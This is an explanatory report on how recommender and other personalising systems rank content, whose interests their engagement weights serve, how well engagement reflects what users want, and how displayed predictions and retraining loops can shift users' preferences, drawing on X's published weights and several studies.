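# Whose interests a personalising AI serves: how systems that predict what users want can shape those wants

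## What does a personalising system do, and who has a stake in it?

A personalising system is software that predicts what a particular user will want or do, and chooses what to show, say or do accordingly. The most familiar kind is the recommender, which selects and orders items such as the posts in a feed, the next video or the products on a shop's front page. Amazon deployed the first large and widely known online recommender in the late 1990s, Netflix followed soon after, and social media companies adopted the technique in the 2010s, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan recounts in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute). Conversational assistants such as ChatGPT are also personalising systems when they tailor an answer to what they have stored or inferred about the person asking.

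The company that deploys such a system, the platform, also sets its objective, which is the quantity engineers build or train the system to maximise. Users see a list of videos, but not the objective or the predictions behind it. Whether the list serves them depends as much on what the platform chose to maximise as on how accurate the predictions are.

### From a click to a ranked feed

In 2023, X (formerly Twitter) became the first very large platform to publish its recommender code in detail, and it has released newer versions since. This makes its "For You" feed, the app's default view, a good case study.

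When a user opens the app, the software fetches their recent likes, replies and shares, and the list of accounts they follow. Past behaviour is the most important input to these systems, mostly because there is so much of it. Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, and skips half of the videos, leaves more than half a million records. Age, language and location help mainly with new users, who have no history yet. Each platform builds its own profile of the user from these records. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization* that users can rarely read this profile, because it exists as numbers inside a model and not as a description.

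Scoring every post on the network for every user would take far too long, so a faster step first picks out candidates. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reports about 1,700 candidates in X's 2025 code. Some come from accounts the user follows, and the rest come from strangers whose posts match the user's apparent interests. Filters before and after the ranking remove posts that are too old, that the user has already seen, or that another model has flagged as unsafe.

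A model then estimates how likely the user is to respond to each remaining candidate in various ways. The description that X (2026) published with its code in May lists fifteen responses, including liking, replying, reposting, following or blocking the author, and reporting the post. Other services predict other outcomes. *The Layout Is the Model* (2025), a paper on recommenders that borrow the design of language models, mentions watch time and purchase value, and gives the example of games ranked by how long a player will probably stay or by expected in-game purchases.

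In Narayanan's account, all these estimates are based on how similar people responded to similar items. Narayanan considers the systems accurate in the aggregate, though not about any one person at any one moment. Users engage with fewer than one in a hundred of the posts they get on most platforms, and with only a little over one in twenty even on TikTok, but these low rates don't show that the predictions are inaccurate. A model that gives a post a 1% chance of a like is correct if one in a hundred such posts is liked.

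To put the candidates in order, the system needs a single number for each. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) describes the typical method, a weighted sum of the predictions, to which platforms often add other signals such as the credibility of the source:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each *p* is the predicted probability (or amount) of one response, and each *w* is the weight the platform gives to that response. X's 2023 weights included 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like (Li and Gao, 2026, *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*). In August 2026 the company published new weights, which lowered the one for a reply to 5. Blocking the author and reporting the post have negative weights, so a higher predicted chance of either pushes an item down.

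These weights apply to predicted responses, though people often read them as values for responses already received. An unsigned blog post on the August code, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, rejects the popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). The formula uses the chance that this particular viewer will report the post. That chance is usually tiny, so reports need a large weight to have any effect.

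The software then sorts the candidates by score, marks down repeated posts by the same author so that no one author fills the feed, and mixes in advertisements. It logs whatever the user does next, including scrolling past, and engineers train later versions of the model on that log. The log contains responses only to items that an earlier version selected. Those responses also partly reflect each item's position rather than the user's taste, because people pay more attention to the top of a list regardless of what is there.

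### Two videos and two sets of weights

Suppose a user has a leaking tap, and a video service has two videos left to choose from. One is a short guide to replacing the washer. The other is a longer review of new taps, with links to a shop that pays the service a commission. The model predicts three responses, and its predictions are exactly right. If the service shows the guide to a thousand people like this user, they will watch it for four minutes on average, 300 will like it, and ten will buy something.

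| | Chance of a like | Minutes watched | Chance of a purchase | Score if a purchase weighs 0 | Score if a purchase weighs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washer guide | 0.30 | 4 | 0.01 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Tap review | 0.10 | 6 | 0.05 | 4.0 | 6.5 |

Both sets of weights give 10 to a like and 0.5 to a minute. With a purchase weight of 0, the guide scores (10 × 0.30) + (0.5 × 4) = 5.0 and the review scores (10 × 0.10) + (0.5 × 6) = 4.0, so the guide comes first. A purchase weight of 50 adds 0.5 to the guide's score and 2.5 to the review's, so the review comes first, 6.5 to 5.5. The review ranks first whenever the purchase weight is above 25.

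The predictions are the same under both sets of weights, so a test of the model's accuracy would not reveal that the second set prioritises a commission over fixing the leak. Li and Gao make the same distinction between estimating how users will react, which is forecasting, and setting what each reaction is worth, which is a judgement the platform makes. Giving weight to purchases is not wrong in itself, since some people with a leaking tap need a new one, but the formula counts a sale the same whether or not the buyer needed the tap.

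The example has two items with close scores and one large new weight, so it doesn't show how often a change of weights would reorder a real feed. Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 ranking on a collection of posts about the 2024 US election and then applied the August 2026 weights. The order barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.995, where 1 means an identical order), even though the reply weight had fallen by almost two thirds. Presumably posts that draw replies tend to draw likes as well, so the exact weights matter little. More drastic settings did matter, and putting all the weight on quoting (reposting with a comment) in effect produced a different ranking model. These results come from a simulation that didn't use X's production data.

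Outsiders can seldom check which weights a platform is using. In 2023, Twitter became the first major social media platform to publish its engagement formula. Narayanan noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* that the weights were not in the code because staff adjust them too often, so the company had to publish them separately. In the 2025 code, Bekavac and Mayer found 13 points where the live feed depends on a model, service, list or setting missing from the release. According to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, the August 2026 release did include weights, but X held back the models that predict whether a post breaks its rules.

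### The parties

The user wants something worth the time, such as an answer, a laugh, news of friends or a way to fix a dripping tap. A platform can infer such wants from what the person does (revealed preference) or ask about them (stated preference). *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) describes weaknesses in both. People choose with limited time and knowledge, so their choices are imperfect evidence of what they want. When asked, they may not answer honestly, and the wording of the question can sway them. Commercial recommenders rely mostly on behaviour because systems that drew on users' ratings turned out worse at predicting behaviour, but that test strongly favours behavioural data.

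A platform aims to earn revenue, keep users coming back and perhaps do some civic good. It can't choose each recommendation by these aims directly, because nobody can measure how a single recommendation affects next year's revenue. It uses engagement instead, which Narayanan describes as a proxy for the platform's larger aims. Engagement means recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time, replies and return visits, most of which the platform can observe within minutes.

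Advertisers and sellers want attention and sales, and pay for both. *TwERC* (2023), a paper on Twitter's advertising system, describes a ranking that combines predicted engagement with the advertiser's bid, so the amount offered directly affects an ad's score. Creators, who make the posts and videos, want an audience. When a recommender rather than a subscriber list determines who sees their work, a change in the ranking can wipe out their reach at any time. Some creators also pay. In 2023 Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by a factor of two to four, although Narayanan warns that nobody outside the company could tell how much extra reach this bought.

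Personalising systems can also affect people who may never use them. A false rumour affects the person it is about, and emissions from making a product affect people who never bought it. A platform can take these people's interests into account too. *Trading Engagement for Sustainability* (2026) adds one setting to a shop recommender built on Amazon reviews. At 0 the recommender ranks products only by predicted engagement, at 1 only by carbon footprint, and in between by a mix of the two.

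Li and Gao tried something similar for posts that link to unreliable sources. A weighted sum lets enough predicted likes make up for a lack of predicted replies, so they added a rule that lowers a post's score unless its predicted replies and quotes reach a certain level. At a moderate setting, unreliable posts' share of exposure fell by 5% in the simulation, and expected engagement per view rose by 17%. About 97% of the posts in the collection had no credibility label, so the 5% figure is based on a small part of it. Still, the result suggests that a platform can consider outsiders' interests without losing engagement.

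### Why they often want the same thing

People stop using a feed that wastes their time, and advertisers and creators leave with them. This is the basic case for personalisation, and it is strong. Instagram reported that in 2016 users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds. Most people were going to miss most posts under any ordering, but a good ranking could put the dull ones among those they missed. *Related Pins at Pinterest* (2017) reports that users became over 30% more likely to save or click on a result when Pinterest, a site for collecting images and ideas, first added a ranking learned from data to its related-items feature. The users probably gained here along with the company, because people save an image for their own later use, which makes saves better evidence of a benefit than clicks alone.

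How closely these interests align depends partly on the system's horizon, or how far ahead it counts reward. A myopic system counts only the next step. Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by the chance of a click, and creators responded with misleading or sexualised thumbnails. The company then switched to expected watch time, which at least accounts for what happens after the click. The weighted sum is also myopic if all its terms are immediate responses to one item. Facebook's engineers apparently tried to correct for this by hand. They raised the scores of posts from friends and family, accepting some loss of immediate engagement for the sake of long-term satisfaction that the system could not measure.

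A platform that plans for the long term has reason to care about a user who bought a tap they didn't need, because that user may not come back. It has much less reason to care if the user never finds out or has nowhere else to go. In those cases a conflict of interest remains, because the best action for the user differs from the best action for the platform or its paying partner. Edelson writes in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them* that business models drive the design of feeds, and that the safest choice is sometimes not the most profitable.

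### Running ahead of the user

Personalising systems differ in how much they do before the user asks for anything. A search engine, or an assistant answering a question, starts from a request, whose wording limits what it can sensibly return. A feed ranks items without a request, and Narayanan observes that this gives the platform almost complete control over what to recommend. A proactive assistant also acts without a request, and might read a message about a leak and order a washer to fix it. Its mistakes can take more effort to correct than a feed's, because the user has to return a wrong part but can scroll past a bad recommendation.

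Assistants also let people make more detailed requests than a search box did. Liu and colleagues give the example of a traveller who wants a quiet hotel near a venue rather than a photogenic one, a preference that clicks would hardly reveal. They warn that when an assistant presents one or two options as advice, users will find it harder to tell advice from advertising.

### Three ways of failing a user

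A system can mismeasure what a user wants. For example, someone watches a tap review for six minutes out of boredom, and the system treats this as interest and recommends more tap reviews. Twitter's feed seems to have had this kind of problem, since *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that users did not prefer the political posts that the engagement ranking picked for them.

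A system can also change what people want. After a month of seeing gleaming kitchens, the person who wanted a dry floor wants a new kitchen, and the system's initially wrong predictions have become right. Franklin and colleagues argue that behaviour shapes preferences, just as preferences shape behaviour, so software designed to change what people click on may also change what they like.

Or a system can serve someone else. The purchase weight of 50 did this with perfect predictions and without changing what the user wanted.

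Fixing one of these failures may leave the others unchanged or make them worse. With better measurement, the system would not have shown the bored viewer tap reviews, but the shop would also have learned which viewers were the easiest to sell a tap to.

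## How well does engagement measure what users want?

A platform that wants to please its users learns what they like mostly by watching what they do. Data on behaviour is easy to collect because the app logs it anyway, and it covers every user and nearly every item they see. Survey answers are much scarcer, because a platform can ask only a few people about a few posts before the questions become a nuisance.

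Ranking by predicted behaviour also keeps people coming back, which platforms call retention. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) consider the evidence for this strong in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, which draws on public evidence and a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. The usual comparison is with a chronological feed, which puts the newest posts first. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over the next three months. Twitter had kept one group of users on a chronological feed since 2016, and in 2022 researchers reported that this group saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

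These experiments don't isolate the effect of predicting engagement, because the normal feeds also contained quality scores and other adjustments. They also changed the feed for only some viewers, so creators had no reason to post differently. But the differences lasted for months or years, so they can't just reflect people getting used to a new layout.

Inferring that people get more of what they want because they stay longer assumes that their choices reveal their preferences. This assumption can fail in two ways. As Ashton and Franklin (2022) point out in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, people can choose only from what is in front of them, so a click may just mean that the other posts were worse. People also sometimes choose things they would rather not want, which Ashton and Franklin call guilty pleasures.

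### Two selves and one feed

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built a mathematical model of the second problem. They start with a party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of crisps. The host concludes that the guest loves crisps and refills the bowl, but the guest was hoping someone would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the host would probably have been right. Like the host, the platform in the model aims only to make its users happy, so any harm comes from how it interprets their behaviour.

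The user in the model has two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the item on the screen, and with probability *p* it likes the item enough that the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content. The reflective self decides whether to open the app and, if the impulsive self lets it, when to leave. Each item is worth *v* on average to the reflective self. After each item, the reflective self wants another with probability *q*, and once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. With every item, the user also gives up *W*, the value of whatever they would otherwise be doing.

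A visit therefore has two stretches. In the first, the reflective self wants to be there. This lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of v − W. In the second, the reflective self has had enough but the impulsive self keeps scrolling. This lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs W. Adding the two stretches together gives:

items seen = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

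value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the second sum is negative, the reflective self foresees this and doesn't open the app, so both quantities are zero.

Suppose *q* is 0.9, *v* is 1.9 and *W* is 1. The reflective self then wants ten items on average and gains 0.9 from each, or 9 in total. Now suppose the platform gradually switches to posts that are harder to stop scrolling through, which raises *p* and changes nothing else.

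| Moreishness (p) | Items seen after the user has had enough | Items seen per visit | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 11 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 14 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 19 | 0 |
| 0.95 | none, because the user stays away | 0 | 0 |

The platform can observe the third column but not the fourth. Each of the first three changes makes visits longer, so a platform that tests for session length would keep all of them. When *p* reaches 0.9, visits are almost twice as long and the user gets nothing out of them. After the next change, the user, who had been the platform's most engaged, quits, and the platform doesn't know why.

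This result holds for other numbers too. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the platform can vary only moreishness, visits are longest at exactly the level of moreishness where their value to the user reaches zero. While a visit still has some value to the user, slightly more moreishness makes it longer, so visit length can't peak at a lower level.

Longer visits can also mean that users are better off. If the platform found posts that held the reflective self's interest for 19 items on average, with *p* at 0, each visit would be worth 17.1 to the user. The platform couldn't tell this feed from the worthless one by session length alone, because both produce visits of 19 items.

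Moreishness is not always bad either, because gripping posts may also be more enjoyable. Suppose the value of an item rises with moreishness, so that *v* is 1.9 + 0.4*p*. Raising *p* from 0 to 0.5 then increases the value of a visit from 9 to 10. Raising *p* further lowers the value, which is down to 3.6 when *p* is 0.9. Visits get longer the whole way, so the platform could not tell from their length where to stop.

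The model can't show whether any actual feed is more like crisps or salad. It also assumes that users can tell in advance how a visit will turn out on average. This assumption favours the platform, since people who misjudge their visits might keep coming back even when doing so leaves them worse off. The model also counts only the reflective self's gains as the user's own, which is open to dispute.

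Real platforms observe much more than session length. Return visits seem especially useful, because in the model only the reflective self decides to open the app. But the user in the table keeps opening it until all 9 units of value are gone, so retention would reveal the problem very late. Real people have better things to do on some days than on others, so their visits would probably decline sooner.

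### Asking users about their own feeds

Researchers can look for such a gap in a real feed by comparing the posts that the ranking picks with the posts that users say they want. Smitha Milli and colleagues did this for Twitter in February 2023 and reported the audit in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They recruited 806 adults in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week. Each participant installed a browser extension that covered the page while it collected the first ten tweets in their engagement-ranked feed. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts that the participant followed.

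Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, with the two lists mixed in random order. For each one, they said which emotions the author was expressing and how the tweet made them feel. If a tweet was political, they also judged how partisan it was and whether it was hostile to the other side. Finally, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

The audit's comparison with followed accounts measures what the ranking adds to the user's own choice of whom to follow. Someone who follows angry people will see angry tweets under any ranking, and earlier studies often couldn't separate this from the algorithm's effect.

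The study reports differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much ratings vary within the chronological list. By convention, 0.2 SD is a small difference and 0.5 SD a medium one. Tweets picked by the engagement ranking expressed more anger than those in the chronological list (0.47 SD), and they were more partisan and more hostile to the other side (0.24 SD each). For political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD. Readers felt angrier (0.27 SD) but also slightly happier (0.12 SD). The researchers had predicted that readers would feel happier and less angry. They reasoned that a platform tests its ranking for retention and that people return to what puts them in a good mood.

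Overall, participants preferred the engagement-ranked tweets to the chronological ones by only 0.06 standard deviations, so engagement ranking did about as well as showing the newest tweets. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological selection by 0.18 standard deviations. The second result gets more attention, but the first is evidence against the view that engagement ranking simply gives people what they don't want.

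Twitter's chronological group saw 38% fewer posts a day, so it is odd that the other group's extra use came with so little extra stated value. The two-selves model would predict something like this, although the two figures come from different studies and measure different things. A less worrying possibility is that the answer scale, which offered only yes, no or indifferent, missed a real difference in how much participants enjoyed the tweets.

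Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preferences, keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of the twenty or so they had rated. These tweets were less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement-ranked ones. But almost all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such attacks, hostility fell sharply and readers didn't see more from their own side.

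The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the simulation had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement ranking. It also used people's actual answers about every tweet, whereas a platform would have to predict them. At a workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues, one platform reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, where 1 would be a perfect match.

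### What the published weights reward

Twitter published its ranking formula a few weeks after the audit. Besides the weights for likes, replies and reposts, the formula included weights of 75 for a reply that the post's author then engages with, −74 for negative feedback and −369 for a report, according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*. The company promised to keep the code up to date but didn't (Social Media Today, *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*). It released a new version in January 2026, apparently without the weights (Leibniz Institute for Media Research, *Code of X's Algorithm Published*).

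X added the weights on 13 August 2026, and *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like") (Antipov, 2026) lists them. The latest values come from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread posted around the start of December 2026 by Mick, a user who goes through each release with the help of an AI model. These latest values are one person's reading of the code.

| Predicted response | 2023 | August 2026 | December 2026 |
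|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5, or 20 if the user and author follow each other | 20 if they follow each other |
| Sharing by copied link | not listed | 20 | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −74 (negative feedback in general) | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Report | −369 | −234 | −234 |

X's formula combines very different kinds of evidence about what people want. A tap on "not interested" is close to a stated preference, and X increased its weight by 29% between August and December. But the weight of a like grew by 42% in the same period, so "not interested" fell from 86 times the weight of a like to 79 times, although it rose relative to the weight of a report.

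Time spent looking at a post is at the other extreme, since it requires no decision at all. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* gives its weight in the August code as 0.004 per second. This looks negligible, but ten expected seconds would add 0.04 to a score, and a 1% chance of a like adds only 0.005. (This assumes that the code enters plain seconds into the formula without rescaling them.)

Weighting replies heavily also gives creators a reason to solicit them. A reply is decent evidence of interest when someone has something to say, but much weaker evidence when the author has solicited it. Mick reports that X added labels in November for posts that push people to reply, share or click. X says its ranking doesn't count predicted replies for posts with the reply label, but Mick couldn't confirm from the public code that this was already in force.

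Facebook had a similar problem on a larger scale. In 2018 it changed its objective to "meaningful social interactions", which favoured comments and other exchanges between people. By 2021 it had stopped ranking political posts higher because they were predicted to get comments or shares. Two other platforms at the workshop also used modified rankings for political and health content. Several participants had found that the most engaging posts on these topics tended to be the worst. This fits the Twitter audit, in which ranking by engagement did slightly better overall than showing the newest posts, but worse on politics.

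Changing the weights may also achieve less than changing the data. In an analysis for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan writes that two different algorithms trained on the same data usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two sets of data. A platform looking for a different measure of what people want may therefore need to collect different data.

### What platforms found when they tried other signals

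Many platforms already give each post a quality score that is the same for every viewer. The score may come from paid raters, a model trained on their ratings, or simple rules. Most of the platforms in the review by Cunningham and colleagues put substantial weight on such scores, and two experiments in the review help explain why.

In one experiment, Facebook removed some of the quality scores from the ranking for a random group of users, which mainly let in more clickbait and pages full of advertisements. These users were more active than others after a month, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but less active after two years. In another experiment, YouTube lowered the ranking of tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the comparison group.

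Platforms typically decide whether to launch a change after testing it for one or two weeks. At that point, the worse feed would probably have looked better in both of these experiments. These are only two cases, and they may not be typical, because the public knows about them through leaked documents, journalism and an executive's account. Still, they are about the closest thing to direct evidence that a feed can increase engagement now by giving people less of what brings them back later.

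A platform can test only a few of the possible combinations of weights for their effect on long-term retention, because each experiment has to be large and long. Past data are more plentiful but harder to interpret, because people who comment a lot differ from those who don't in ways the platform can't observe. The workshop participants had rules of thumb instead. One is that actions that take time, effort or intention, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking a post, tend to predict retention better than quick ones. X's weights partly follow this pattern. Copied links count far more than likes, but according to Mick, bookmarks count for nothing.

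Platforms also survey users about individual posts. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used models that predict how a person would answer questions like "Was this post worth your time?" In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added these predictions to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models was correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence for this.

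Buttons such as "show me less" let users state a preference without waiting for a survey. On most platforms, only a few percent of people use any such control other than following accounts. Facebook found in 2022 that people gave about one negative reaction for every 200 positive ones. Such rare signals can still be useful if a model can generalise from them. When Facebook used a lightweight version of these buttons (the small X in the corner of a post) to predict what people would dislike, the share of posts that users called worth their time rose by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%.

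People may be unhappy with a default setting even if few of them change it. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of people chose to hide the number of likes on posts when they had to turn the option on. When likes were hidden by default, 35% left them hidden. Neither figure measures how many people want like counts hidden, because most people leave settings alone.

Platforms can ask people whether they are satisfied with the service overall, but the answers hardly change when the feed's ranking does. In a 2018 test, the switch to "meaningful social interactions" increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months. Even a very large platform therefore finds it hard to tell whether a change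 to its feed has improved people's lives, though it can measure their clicks much more easily.

### The case for engagement

Surveys have their own biases, some worse than those of behavioural data. Workshop participants had often found that answers differed greatly depending on whether people were asked if they like a post or if it is good for the world. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose the "good for the world" question because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. The purpose may have been good, but a platform that can choose its question this way can also use users' supposed wishes to justify a decision it has already made.

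People may also answer surveys as the person they would like to be. Someone might say they want more documentaries, but enjoy a football match far more after a long day at work. If the platform ranks by the survey answer, it fills their feed with films they keep skipping. Ranking by their behaviour would soon correct the mistake. Quick choices are at least responses to actual posts, made when the person sees them, though the two-selves model treats them as the less reliable evidence.

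Controls have a different weakness, which is that people can use them against others. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study of Twitter users who reported posts and accounts to help themselves or a cause. Some platforms therefore limit how much these signals affect the ranking.

Replacing the ranked feeds on Facebook, Instagram and Twitter with chronological ones would have given people a worse mix of posts, at least in terms of untrustworthy sources and abuse. In the chronological feeds that Facebook and Instagram tested in 2020, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources was 70% higher on Facebook and 20% higher on Instagram. In Twitter's chronological group, the rate of posts that the company classed as marginally abusive was about 8% higher, although these users saw far fewer posts in total. The normal feeds used quality scores as well as engagement predictions, so the differences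 aren't due to engagement predictions alone.

The most striking evidence for personalisation comes from shopping. Tianshu Sun and colleagues worked with Alibaba, which runs China's largest shopping platform, to test what would happen if a law banned the use of personal data in recommendations. Their experiment, described in *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*, covered 555,800 randomly chosen customers. For the treatment group, the home page algorithm could no longer use any personal data, while the control group's home page stayed as it was.

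Sun's business school, CKGSB (2024), reports that without personal data, the share of recommendations that customers clicked on fell by 75.3% and the value of sales fell by 81.1%. The home page drew on about 280,000 products instead of 4 million, and the top 1,000 products took up 90% of the recommended slots. Small and medium-sized sellers lost 90% of their sales, compared with 79% for the leading ones. Customers with less money to spend also did worse.

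These effects are far larger than the fractions of a percent that most changes to a feed produce. A purchase is also better evidence of a want than a click, because it costs money. But sales are still a measure of behaviour, and the figures don't separate useful purchases from ones that people regretted. The ban applied only to the home page, so some customers may have searched for the same product and bought it anyway. The loss to small sellers is easier to interpret. A shopper who has never heard of a niche product can't search for it by name, so its seller depends on a system that can guess who might like it.

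The experiment compared a home page that used personal data with one that didn't, and both were presumably designed to get people to click and buy. A shop could use the same data for a different objective, such as recommending products that similar customers bought and kept.

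## How can a prediction change the want it predicts?

A forecast about people often affects what they do. A bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome, and they count recommendations as an example. Acting on a prediction can also make it wrong. In a survey with the same title, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) note that a forecast of light traffic on one road can send drivers there and fill it up.

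The bank only wants an accurate forecast. Similarly, a recommender can change what people want even if engineers trained it only to predict the next click. Some objectives reward a system for changing its users, but the mechanisms described here work without such a reward.

### Four mechanisms

The simplest mechanism is limited exposure, because people can't come to like something they never see. If a recommender predicts that a user has no interest in jazz, it shows them none, and so collects no data that could correct the prediction. Any ranking limits exposure, even an impersonal one. Alibaba's home page, for example, drew on far fewer products when it could not use personal data. But a personalised feed leaves out different things for each person, based on the profile it already has of them.

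A prediction can also act as an anchor, a number that people start from when making a judgement and don't move far enough away from. This can happen only if the service displays the prediction, for example as the number of stars it expects the user to give a film.

Habit and familiarity change what people like. Franklin and colleagues point out that people tend to prefer activities they find easy, and that practice builds skill. Someone who watches a few chess videos because they came first in the feed may follow the next game better and enjoy it more. This argument draws on general psychological research rather than experiments with recommenders, so we can't infer from it how large the effect is in a feed.

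Retraining can make a small, temporary influence on what someone wants self-reinforcing. Engineers train each new version of a model on recent behaviour, some of which the previous version caused. If exposure, an anchor or habit has moved someone slightly towards chess, the new model treats this as the person's taste and recommends more chess, which can move them further.

### How far people follow a displayed rating

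Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues measured anchoring in three laboratory experiments. They published the results in the *DecisionsRecSys11 Proceedings* in 2011 and in a journal version, *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, in 2013. In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it from 1 to 5. Most of them also saw a rating of either 1.5 or 4.5 that a recommender had supposedly predicted for them, but the researchers had made it up.

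People who saw no prediction rated the episode 3.22 on average. Those who saw the high number before watching gave it 3.48, and those who saw the low number gave it 2.78. The results were similar when people saw the number after the episode, so the anchor probably affected how they chose a rating rather than how much they enjoyed watching. When the researchers made the system seem less reliable by describing it as being in an early stage of development, the gap between the high and low groups shrank from 0.70 points to 0.25 and was no longer statistically significant.

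The second experiment used a real recommender and 197 new participants. The researchers raised some of its predictions by 1.5 points, lowered others by 1.5 and left the rest alone. On average, people who saw a raised prediction rated the show 0.40 points above the original prediction, and people who saw a lowered one rated it 0.12 points below. Showing an unaltered prediction made practically no difference compared with showing none.

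In the third experiment, 61 people each rated 40 jokes next to their predicted ratings, and the researchers had altered 30 of these predictions.

| Change to the displayed prediction | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | none | +0.5 | +1 | +1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating minus the original prediction | −0.53 | −0.41 | −0.23 | −0.20 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.53 |

On average, ratings moved by 0.35 points for every point that the researchers added or took away. An effect of this size would make an inaccurate recommender seem more accurate than it is. Suppose a user would give a joke 3 stars, but the system predicts and displays 4. The effect would raise the user's rating to 3.35, so the measured error would be 0.65 instead of 1. The next model would then train on a rating of 3.35 instead of 3.

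ERIM's *Understanding the Effects of Recommender Systems on Consumer Views and Behaviors*, a summary of later studies, reports that displayed recommendations affect how much people are willing to pay, as well as how they rate things. The effect on payment matters because people might copy a displayed number into a rating without wanting anything different. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, found that displaying ratings graphically weakens their anchoring effect but doesn't remove it. The three original experiments measured immediate reactions, and the researchers left open how far repeated biased predictions could influence someone.

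### A loop in numbers

Suppose a video service can show the user with the leaking tap either kitchen makeovers or repair guides. At first it shows equal numbers of each, and the user clicks on 31% of the makeovers and 29% of the guides. This user likes a topic more as it becomes more familiar, so their click rate for a topic rises by 4 percentage points when its share of the feed rises by 10 points, and falls by 4 when its share falls by 10.

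After each round, the service retrains its model on the latest clicks, and the model estimates both click rates exactly. Under a cautious rule, the service then shows the two topics in proportion to their click rates, so the second round contains 31/(31 + 29) = 51.7% makeovers. A bolder rule uses the squares of the click rates, which gives 31²/(31² + 29²) = 53.3%.

| Round | Cautious rule: makeovers in the feed | Cautious rule: click rate for makeovers | Bolder rule: makeovers in the feed | Bolder rule: click rate for makeovers |
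|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 31% | 50% | 31% |
| 2 | 51.7% | 31.7% | 53.3% | 32.3% |
| 3 | 52.8% | 32.1% | 57.7% | 34.1% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 32.6% | 70.3% | 39.1% |
| 10 | 54.9% | 32.9% | 94.3% | 48.7% |
| Eventually | 55% | 33% | 95% | 49% |

Under the cautious rule, each extra percentage point of makeovers adds two-thirds of a point to the next round's share, so the changes die out. Under the bolder rule, each extra point adds about one and a third points at first, and the changes grow until the guides have almost disappeared. By then the user clicks on 49% of makeovers and 11% of guides, which looks like a strong preference. Clicks have risen from 30 to 47 per hundred videos, although neither rule takes future clicks into account.

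The user's apparent taste also depends on what the service happens to show first. If the first feed had contained 30% makeovers instead of 50%, the bolder rule would have ended up at 10% makeovers, and the same user would then click on 15% of makeovers and 45% of guides. The model's predictions would be exactly right in either case.

The familiarity effect in this example is invented, and the result depends heavily on its size. If the effect were half as large, even the bolder rule would settle at about 60% makeovers when starting from an equal mix.

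### When the loop runs away

*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021, researchers at Harvard and Facebook) studies this kind of loop mathematically. Its model uses matrix factorisation, a common technique that describes each item by a list of numbers, *x*, and each user by a list of the same length, *u*. Multiplying the two lists term by term and adding up the results gives the item's score for that user. A score of zero means a 50% predicted chance that the user will like the item, and higher scores mean higher chances. The system picks items at random, with higher-scoring items more likely to be picked, and adjusts *u* after each response.

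In the model, users' preferences drift away from the predictions. A user is slightly more likely than predicted to like an item with a positive score, and slightly less likely than predicted to like one with a negative score. The drift is strongest for moderate scores and fades for items the user already has a firm opinion about.

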